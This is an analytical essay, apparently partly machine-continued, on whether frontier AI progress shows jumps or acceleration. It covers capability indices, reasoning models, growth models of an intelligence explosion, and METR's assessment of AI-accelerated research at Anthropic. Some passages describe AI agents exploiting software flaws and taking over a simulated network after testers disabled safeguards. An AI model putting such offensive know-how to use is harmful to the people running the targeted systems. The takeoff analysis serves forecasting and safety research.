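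The date of the break is uncertain too. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. The April date could be too early because a fitted line that can bend but not jump may have to start bending before a sudden step. Non-reasoning models may also have begun to improve faster by then.

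### Whether reasoning was a missing gear

Reasoning is the best candidate so far for a missing gear in frontier AI. Developers used reinforcement learning to reward language models that already worked for reaching correct answers after reasoning at length. Epoch's April report notes that within a few months, models began to write out their reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models spent more computation on each answer. Because these changes happened so close together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

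Some developers released closely related models with and without extended reasoning. Epoch AI's scores for them give a rough idea of what it added.

| Developer | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024: 133.1 | R1, January 2025: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025: 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025: 144.8 | 5.7 |
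| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024: 135.2 | Flash Thinking, January 2025: 136.2 | 1.0 |

The first two gains each equal about a year of progress at the older rate, and the third about two months. A year is a lot for one addition, but all three models were already useful without it. People had also used a crude version for years, getting better answers by asking ordinary models to think step by step. Both facts fit the gradualists' account better than the view that AI is like a machine that barely runs until its last part is in place.

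Rivals caught up quickly. DeepSeek's R1 beat o1-preview and o1-mini four months after their release, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so a month later. OpenAI's full o1, released in December 2024, led the index for a little over three months, according to Epoch AI, whereas GPT-4 had led for about a year. GPT-4.5, a very large model without extended reasoning, also caught up with o1-mini, scoring 137.6 in February 2025, five and a half months after o1-mini's release. Yudkowsky had suggested that a developer only days ahead might gain an unbeatable lead from a final small component. OpenAI was months ahead with extended reasoning and did not gain such a lead.

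The gain may also be narrower than the index suggests. The three measures on which progress accelerated focus on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are harder to judge.

WeirdML complicates that explanation, because a computer can check its results too. Epoch suggests that the difference is the format. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. If Epoch is right, models don't automatically improve faster on a task because it is easy to check, and they improve fastest at the kinds of work they have practised. A missing gear for general intelligence should have improved results on WeirdML as well.

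### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations because of its ability to attack software. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI. It uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

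Anthropic divided the recent slope of its trend by the earlier slope and got a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it placed the break. When the recent part of the trend contains only one or two models, this method can't distinguish a change of rate from a level jump, so the higher ratio may not mean that progress had become four times as fast. Mythos Preview came two months after the previous record. A one-off gain of 6 points over two months adds 36 points a year to the slope, even if progress then returns to its old rate.

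Measuring how far a model is above the earlier trend line avoids this problem. Anthropic did so in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller release that followed nine days later. The scores of the company's record-setting models up to February had risen by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is within the margin of error.

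Scores for later models show what happened to the lead. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Mythos Preview at 159.2 on Anthropic's index. The other two scores come from Anthropic's later reports.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score | Old trend extended | Points above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 159.2 | 153.4 | 5.8 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 159.5 | 155.7 | 3.8 |
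| Opus 5 | 24 July | 160.7 | 157.4 | 3.3 |

Fable 5.1, out by early September, scored 162.0, still three or four points above the old trend. The lead therefore shrank by about a third in two months and then stayed roughly the same. That looks like a small one-time jump, equal to about three months of progress, followed by progress at roughly the old rate. The differences are so small that a different mix of benchmarks could change this pattern. Anthropic called its choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, and it had few tests hard enough to score Mythos Preview precisely.

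The most likely explanation for a jump above the trend is model size. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post by Mowshowitz, argues that Mythos was above the trend because it benefited from its larger size, while Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the line. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, did unusually well on a test of factual knowledge. This is indirect evidence that the model is large, because accuracy on that test rises with size among models with downloadable weights. A company that starts training a much larger class of model may get several months of progress at once, but it has to move up another class to repeat the gain.

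Anthropic credited particular advances by its human researchers and said that AI had given them no significant help. It based this on interviews with the people involved and would not publish the details. Both explanations could be true, since training a much larger model well is itself a research problem.

Anthropic's trend also differs from the industry's. On Epoch's public index, Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, half a point, or about two weeks of progress, above the trend line for reasoning models. If Mythos Preview was nearly as capable in April, as Anthropic's scores imply, it was two to three months ahead of the industry's trend. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's score to Epoch's scale and got a less impressive jump than Anthropic's figures suggest, although his score for the older Claude 3 Opus did not match Epoch's. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released 16 days after Mythos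 Preview, scored 161.7, less than a point below Fable 5.

### A larger step in cybersecurity

Mythos Preview stood out more in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

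Some earlier comparisons had found the two models about equal, partly because testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Both models were also already close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which hid a gap that appeared on harder tests.

Most of these benchmarks measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The evidence for a jump in finding unknown flaws is weaker. A group of 21 organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But part of this increase may have come from higher spending. Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false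 alarms.

Anthropic described its next model, Mythos 5, as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity and said its ability to automate AI research was on the expected trend line.

### GPT-6 Astra and the models of late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company had used more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he believed it had reached AGI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra the same overall score as Claude Fable 5.1, released shortly before.

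Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports that the best score on Epoch's index had reached 173 by late 2026, but does not name the model that achieved it. How far this score was above the trend depends on when the model came out. The table compares two candidates with Epoch's September forecast, which gives a 90% range for the next record-setting model at each date.

| If the record belongs to | Release | Forecast | 90% range | Lead over forecast |
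|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 | 7.7 points, or 6.5 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 | 5.1 points, or 4.3 months |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also came out in November, so its lead would be close to Fable 5.2's. These figures are probably all about a month too high, because Epoch's updates have since raised the scores of several other 2026 models by about a point. If GPT-6 Astra set the record, it was slightly outside the forecast range and may have been a small level jump, but a record set by a November model would be within the range and need no special explanation.

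Fast continuous growth had already changed the rankings a great deal. GPT-5.2 ranked second on the index when OpenAI released it in December 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* now lists it in a tie for 44th.

### When the test is pass or fail

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported a much more dramatic result in December 2026. It had tested whether AI agents could take over its hardest simulated company network without help. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July, had never succeeded, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

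Tests that give partial credit show a smaller step between the two generations. OpenAI reported that the score on ExploitBench, which gives credit for each stage of an attack, rose from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitGym, a collection of 898 real flaws, the share exploited rose from 30.3% to 42.4%. ExploitGym's developers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow a complete attack. If the true figure is 65%, the models went from exploiting 47% of those flaws to exploiting 65% of them.

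Counting only complete takeovers hides partial progress. The institute measures partial progress on some of its other simulated networks by averaging the number of steps completed.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview show a similar contrast. On CyberGym, which measures whether models can reproduce known flaws, the score rose from 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 83%. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, so learning to exploit those two was enough to raise the score sharply.

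Anyone defending a network or a browser cares most about whether an attack works, so the models may have crossed a real threshold in practical impact. But the move from no successes to success in every completed run greatly exaggerates how much AI progressed between July and September.

### Scales without a natural unit

Any acceleration measured on an index can depend on the index's scale. Suppose that four successive models score 1, 2, 4 and 8. Progress seems to be speeding up, but it is steady on a logarithmic scale, and both scales put the models in the same order. The ECI has the same problem, because the distance between two models depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on which benchmarks Epoch includes.

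GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 show how large the effect can be. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150. GPT-5.2, released four months later, scored 152.0 in Epoch's earlier data, 153.3 in its September 2026 data and 155 in its later entry. The apparent rate of progress between the same two models therefore rose from about 6 points a year to 10 and then to 14.

Scores near the top of a benchmark are especially unreliable. In the index's formula, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as about 18 times as much capability gain as a rise from 50% to 51%, so a few faulty questions can greatly affect a leading model's score. Scores also depend on the software around the model. The programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with OpenAI's own software and 62.7% with the test's standard software.

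This objection does not apply to the head start of the first reasoning models. On this set of benchmarks, no non-reasoning model matched o1-mini for five and a half months. Stretching or compressing the scale would not change that delay, because the models would stay in the same order.

The evidence for a faster rate is weaker. The best model on Epoch's older line scored only 137.6, so nearly all the models that set records above that level use extended reasoning. If points are easier to gain in the upper part of the scale, progress there would look faster with or without extended reasoning.

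METR's time horizon provides a partial check because it is measured in hours, which are not an arbitrary unit. Its doubling time also became shorter, so the acceleration is not peculiar to Epoch's scale. But measuring progress in doublings instead of hours is also a choice, and METR's tasks come mostly from software, where developers have trained their models hardest. Unrelated quirks of the ECI and METR's measure are unlikely to have produced a break at about the same time. Heavy training on the same kinds of task would explain the agreement more simply, and in that case the acceleration is real but limited to those tasks.

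### Why ten years is a poor standard for a young index

Even the two-year estimate for o1-mini is only a fifth of the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts set for a moderate discontinuity, but no model on the index could have reached that threshold. At the older rate of 6.4 points a year, ten years of progress is 64 points, and the best score rose by only 47 points between GPT-4 and late 2026. If OpenAI had released the best model of late 2026 the day after GPT-4, it would have counted as a jump of about seven years under the formula.

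AI Impacts applied its threshold to records that often went back many decades, but Epoch's line for ordinary models covers less than two years and contains only ten models. That is little data for calling a jump robust.

A more suitable test for a young index is to compare a jump with the normal scatter of new models. In mid-September 2024, Epoch's 90% range for the next record on the older trend line ran from about 127 to 138. o1-mini scored 136.6, which was within the range. The full o1 scored 142.7 that December, above the range's upper limit of 139. By this test, the clear break came three months after the first reasoning models. Nobody could have drawn the range this precisely at the time, because doing so required Epoch's later data.

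A step can also be measured by how long the model holds the record, which does not depend on the scale's units. By that measure, GPT-4 is still the largest step since early 2023. It led for about a year, more than three times as long as o1. Its lead lasted partly because the rest of the field was progressing slowly, so even this measure reflects competitors' speed as well as the size of the step.

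## Feedback from AI into AI research: growth models and measurements

No frontier model has come close to a ten-year jump, but AI could move far beyond human level without one. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each advance takes a little less time than the last, and progress accelerates without a sudden jump. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called its result an "intelligence explosion". Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how fast new ideas become harder to find.

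### How long each doubling takes

Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a developer gets from a fixed set of chips. Doubling it is as good as doubling the chips. The crucial number is r, which is how many times efficiency doubles whenever researchers double their cumulative effort, meaning all the work they have ever put into improving it:

efficiency ∝ (cumulative effort)^r

If r is 0.5, for example, researchers must quadruple their cumulative effort to double efficiency once.

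Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, so that twice the efficiency means twice as much research per day. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the previous one, but the AI researchers now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The times in the table assume that the first doubling takes six months.

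| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the previous one | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 27 years | no limit |
| 1 | the same | 5 years | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 38 months | 55 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 20 months | 20.5 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. When r is 0.7, AI research keeps making progress but slows down. When r is 1.2, the entire infinite series of doublings, including the first, takes about nine times as long as the first doubling alone. When r is 2, it takes about 3.4 times as long. Even then, each doubling takes only 29% less time than the one before, so a forecaster who expects them to take equally long would be somewhat too slow each time but would not see a jump at any single point on the chart.

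Efficiency can't double forever. Even a perfect algorithm needs some computation to do a task, and r should fall towards zero as researchers approach that minimum. Training time also limits the pace of improvement. A training run that takes three months can't produce a better model every week, although developers can use one doubling of efficiency to halve the length of the run. A surge therefore requires r to start above 1 and stay there for many doublings.

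Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for several kinds of software from past data. Their estimates were roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision, both with wide error ranges. Researchers also had faster computers each year during these periods, so some of the gain attributed to their effort may have come from the hardware.

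### Davidson's model and Forethought's estimates

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known early model of the whole process in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He combined hardware and algorithms into one quantity, effective training compute. As this quantity grows, AI can do a larger share of the economy's intellectual tasks, including research on chips and software, and this makes effective compute grow faster. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of these tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He gave about a 25% chance that this would take less than a year, 50% less than three years, and 80% less than ten.

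Davidson's best guess was that the second kind of AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, or 13.3 doublings. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve at Ho and colleagues' rate of one doubling every eight months, effective compute doubles 3.5 times a year and grows 10,000-fold in just under four years, even without feedback from AI into research. Much of the speed in his forecast therefore comes from fast ordinary growth, and the feedback shortens the final stretch. The model is now mainly of historical interest, since developers have measured AI's effect on their research.

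In 2025 Davidson, by then at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, turned to the case where hardware stands still. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that r could well be above 1, which would make software progress accelerate once AI had taken over the research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, then estimated how far the acceleration would go. Their result depends on three quantities:

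- how much full automation speeds up software progress at the start, which they put at 2 to 32 times;
- the initial value of r, between 0.4 and 3.6;
- the distance to the limits of software efficiency, between 6 and 16 factors of ten.

They concluded that more than three years of AI progress had about a 60% chance of happening in less than one year, and more than ten years of progress had about a 20% chance. A year of progress here means the amount that hardware and software together have recently produced in a year, but all of it has to come from better software.

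At 3.5 doublings a year, three years of progress is about 10 doublings, or a 1,400-fold gain in efficiency. Ten years is 35 doublings, a gain of more than 10 billion-fold. If software can improve only a million-fold, it reaches that limit after less than six years' worth of progress, however high r is. This helps explain why Davidson and Houlden thought the larger surge was so much less likely. Their ranges are informed guesses, though, and their range for r includes both a loop that fades almost immediately and one that finishes within months.

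### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a million AI workers have to share the chips that a thousand people used to run experiments on, most of them may spend their time waiting.

Economists describe this problem with a formula that combines labour L and computing power for experiments C:

research output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

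ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes √(L × C), and more labour always increases output. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcer input limits output. The table shows how research output changes when labour grows but computing power doesn't.

| ρ | With 10 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
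| 0 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

The rows have fairly similar values at ten times the labour but very different values at the end. We therefore can't infer much from an early speed-up about where a limit lies, unless the limit is very low.

Davidson argued in 2025 that compute would probably not stop a surge early. He noted that estimates of ρ usually come from factories and whole economies, where nobody has tried multiplying the labour a thousandfold. He also argued that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality, and that very able researchers could choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. His argument is strongest for ideas that researchers can test on small models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows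 with scale, which suggests that some of the most valuable ideas are hard to test that way.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether research staff can substitute for research compute. The two looked like good substitutes when compared directly, but like strict complements once the estimate allowed for full-sized experiments getting bigger every year. If they are strict complements, a surge in AI progress would stall without more chips. Data from four companies can't show which estimate is right. The answer depends on how many of the important experiments have to be near the size of the largest models.

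### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, doubted that self-improvement would ever produce sustained, accelerating growth far beyond human intelligence. He thought that such a strong claim needed strong evidence, which its defenders, including Bostrom, had not supplied. He argued that good ideas become harder to find, citing a finding by economists that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. He also argued that the slowest step in a process comes to limit the whole process, and that physical limits eventually end any growth.

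The chip figures support the other side better than they support Thorstad. Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, or about every two years, while research effort doubled only about four times. If cumulative effort grew at about the same rate, r was roughly 5. Ideas did get much harder to find, but each doubling of effort still came with several doublings of density. Chips did not improve themselves because faster chips did not do the research, which AI could change. But chip makers also spent enormous sums on better equipment, so research did not produce all five doublings of density per doubling of effort.

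Thorstad's argument about physical limits does little to weaken Forethought's more modest scenario of three years of progress in one year, which requires only about ten doublings. His argument about slow steps is the same as the compute argument, which nobody has refuted.

He also observed that large increases in computing power tend to bring only modest gains in performance. In chess or weather forecasting, for example, each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much computation as the last. Defenders of the surge can accept this, because if each doubling of efficiency adds the same number of points to an AI's score, the score still rises faster when the doublings come faster.

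Progress is less likely to accelerate if doubling efficiency less than doubles useful research, which is likely when the gain only adds more copies of the same AI. Suppose doubling efficiency multiplies useful research by only 2^0.7, or about 1.6. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 0.7) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1.43. A loop with r = 1.2, which looked explosive in the earlier table, would slow down. Better software can also make an AI smarter instead of just letting more copies run, and this might more than make up for the loss. Estimates of r from past software can't show whether it would, because they measure research done by people.

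### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best measurement of the loop so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small METR team worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay the team but gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

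METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Progress sped up rather than jumping to a new level. By AI Impacts' formula, twelve months at the faster rate put scores about 0.9 years ahead of the earlier trend, and that gain is spread across several models.

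*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's models may have scored too low in the earlier period, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Most of the team judged that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

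Anthropic's public models alone instead suggest a small jump with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at roughly the old rate. METR also had scores for unreleased models, which kept rising above the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these extra points make it hard to maintain that only a single step occurred. But the forum user dprkay (2026) replotted the index in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit well.

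Outsiders can check only part of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR reported that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the METR team found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reported that the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where the redactions mattered to its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement of the redacted material.

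Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. The central estimate in its private report was just below 2, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

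METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. This guess is METR's most important judgement for the feedback argument and also its least certain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. That figure is close to 80% of one doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

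### From faster coding to faster progress

AI has changed programming more visibly than any other part of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people ask for extra features and tests they would not have bothered to write by hand.

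Even if all the code were useful, the effect on AI progress would be much smaller than eightfold. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If output is the square root of code times other work, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or 2.8, times as productive. That researcher still needs chips for experiments. In a formula of Greenblatt's that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, the speed of software progress is proportional to

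labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, 2.8 times the labour makes software progress 1.8 times as fast. At the rates used above, software contributes 1.5 of the 3.5 yearly doublings in AI progress and growth in training compute contributes the rest, so overall progress becomes about 1.3 times as fast. If half the new code is padding, overall progress becomes 1.2 times as fast.

To double overall progress, AI has to speed up researchers much more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that software progress would have to become two to three times as fast, which would require four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the labour figure to perhaps ten times, since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares the result to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside,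 and hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra thought the agreement with her estimate was surprisingly good. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and a randomised trial it ran in 2025 supports that caution. Experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI has improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed as badly.

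In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

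Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defined a labour speed-up more strictly. A fourfold speed-up would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. By that standard, the essay judged a fourfold speed-up very unlikely in April 2026. Cotra's figure requires either that the true speed-up rose a great deal in six months or that METR's 80% is too high.

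*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. This 1.8-fold speed-up is large for two models released a few months apart. But the task had a clear goal and an easily measured result, which are the conditions in which AI helps most, and the study had no group working without AI.

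### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but the compute that researchers use for experiments could still have contributed. Tadepalli argues that once AI had made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling labour makes software progress 2.1 times as fast if the number of chips stays the same, and four times as fast if the chips quadruple too. Tadepalli concludes that counting the extra chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

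If he is right, the feedback loop is weaker than METR's 80% suggests, because part of it works only when a company keeps buying hardware. AI might still be the reason Anthropic bought more hardware, so the two percentages partly measure different things. The lower percentage is more relevant to a surge driven by software alone.

Anthropic could also have been catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's had a single speedup of about the same size in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup might then be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year late, rather than of AI doing research. Nobody had credited OpenAI's speedup to AI research assistants, which were too weak in 2024.

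The catch-up account would also help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, since the baseline then includes OpenAI's faster period. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, about eight months before its progress sped up. The account therefore holds only if the company took that long to apply the method on a large scale, which is possible. METR had access to Anthropic's records of reinforcement learning and still favoured AI as the main cause by October 2026, but its reasons are redacted.

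### What a doubled rate implies about r

A doubling of the rate does not require r to be above 1. Suppose that research hardware doubles every year and that AI does all the research. If efficiency doubles g times a year, research effort doubles 1 + g times, once for the hardware and g times for the software. When growth is steady,

g = r × (1 + g), so g = r ÷ (1 − r)

If effort had also doubled once a year before AI contributed to the research, efficiency would have doubled r times a year. The loop therefore multiplies the speed of software progress by 1 ÷ (1 − r). The speed doubles if r = 0.5 and rises 3.3-fold if r = 0.7. In both cases it then stays at the new level as long as hardware keeps growing. If r is 1 or more, progress keeps accelerating until it meets a limit.

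If METR is right about why Anthropic's rate doubled, gradual feedback is already under way, and it could settle at a higher speed or be the beginning of a surge. METR estimated the change by comparing the slopes before and after October 2025, which gives an average for the year and cannot show whether the rate was still climbing at the end. People also still do essential parts of the work. Bot Mutiny reported from the assessment that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though some researchers saw early signs of this.

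*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into separate links. Davidson thought the link from better models to more research labour was much stronger than he had expected, because about two years of progress on the index had brought a very large increase in labour. He only slightly raised his estimate of the strength of the link from research effort to better models. For the link from research labour to research effort, he thought the result counted against the most extreme views about compute, which hold that extra labour barely helps.

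The table of ρ values shows why he stopped there. If AI made software progress 2.5 times as fast with no extra chips, ρ cannot be −1, because at −1 output could never more than double. But −0.2, which allows a 32-fold speed-up, and −0.4, which limits it to less than sixfold, both remain possible. If Tadepalli is right about the added chips, even −1 may be possible. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

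Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson, looking at the same assessment, said that the evidence for accelerating progress was real but not overwhelming, and that the outcome was still uncertain. His caution seems justified, because the measured speed-up came while Anthropic was adding hardware and people were still choosing much of the research. Progress would also speed up during this period with r below 1, as AI took over more of the work. A loop with r above 1 could be distinguished only later, if progress kept accelerating after AI had taken over nearly all the research and the supply of chips was growing no faster than before.

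## Predictions made by each side and how they fared

Measurements cannot yet show whether the feedback loop will run away. But both sides also made forecasts about the years before human-level AI, and some of those can now be checked. Few of them distinguish the two views. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, so they predict the same things until that point.

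### The Olympiad forecasts

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one disagreement that would soon be settled: whether AI could win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance of gold and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold.

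In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). OpenAI also announced a gold-level result. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened, so Yudkowsky won on gold. Christiano's forecast for the hardest problem did better, because neither company's system solved problem 6.

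Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result should double the odds on the view behind Yudkowsky's forecast. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's share would have risen only from 50% to 52%.

The two men's forecasts were barely based on their theories, although that calculation treats them as if they were. Christiano said he was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that both of them were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. A commenter with experience on the jury of a harder contest thought Christiano had underestimated the chance of gold, because programs could already solve most geometry problems by brute-force algebra, and in a lucky year a few easy problems would supply the remaining points.

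Christiano nevertheless said in advance that a win might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning. He said he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He also said that a surprise in theorem proving would be weak evidence about progress in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

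The path to gold was also fairly gradual. In 2024 DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they needed up to three days for some problems and people had to translate the questions into formal language first. Yudkowsky can fairly claim he was less surprised by how soon AI succeeded, but the result gives little support to the claim that mathematical ability appeared suddenly.

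### Revenue before takeoff

Christiano later proposed a test closer to the main dispute: how much money general AI systems would earn before growth became explosive. On the gradual view, their revenue should first reach tens of trillions of dollars a year. It could be almost any smaller amount on the jump view, and he suggested a range from $10 million, about what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion.

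He spread the jump view's probability evenly over the six factors of ten in that range. Each time revenue grows another tenfold without a takeoff, the jump view loses a sixth of its original probability, while the gradual view loses none.

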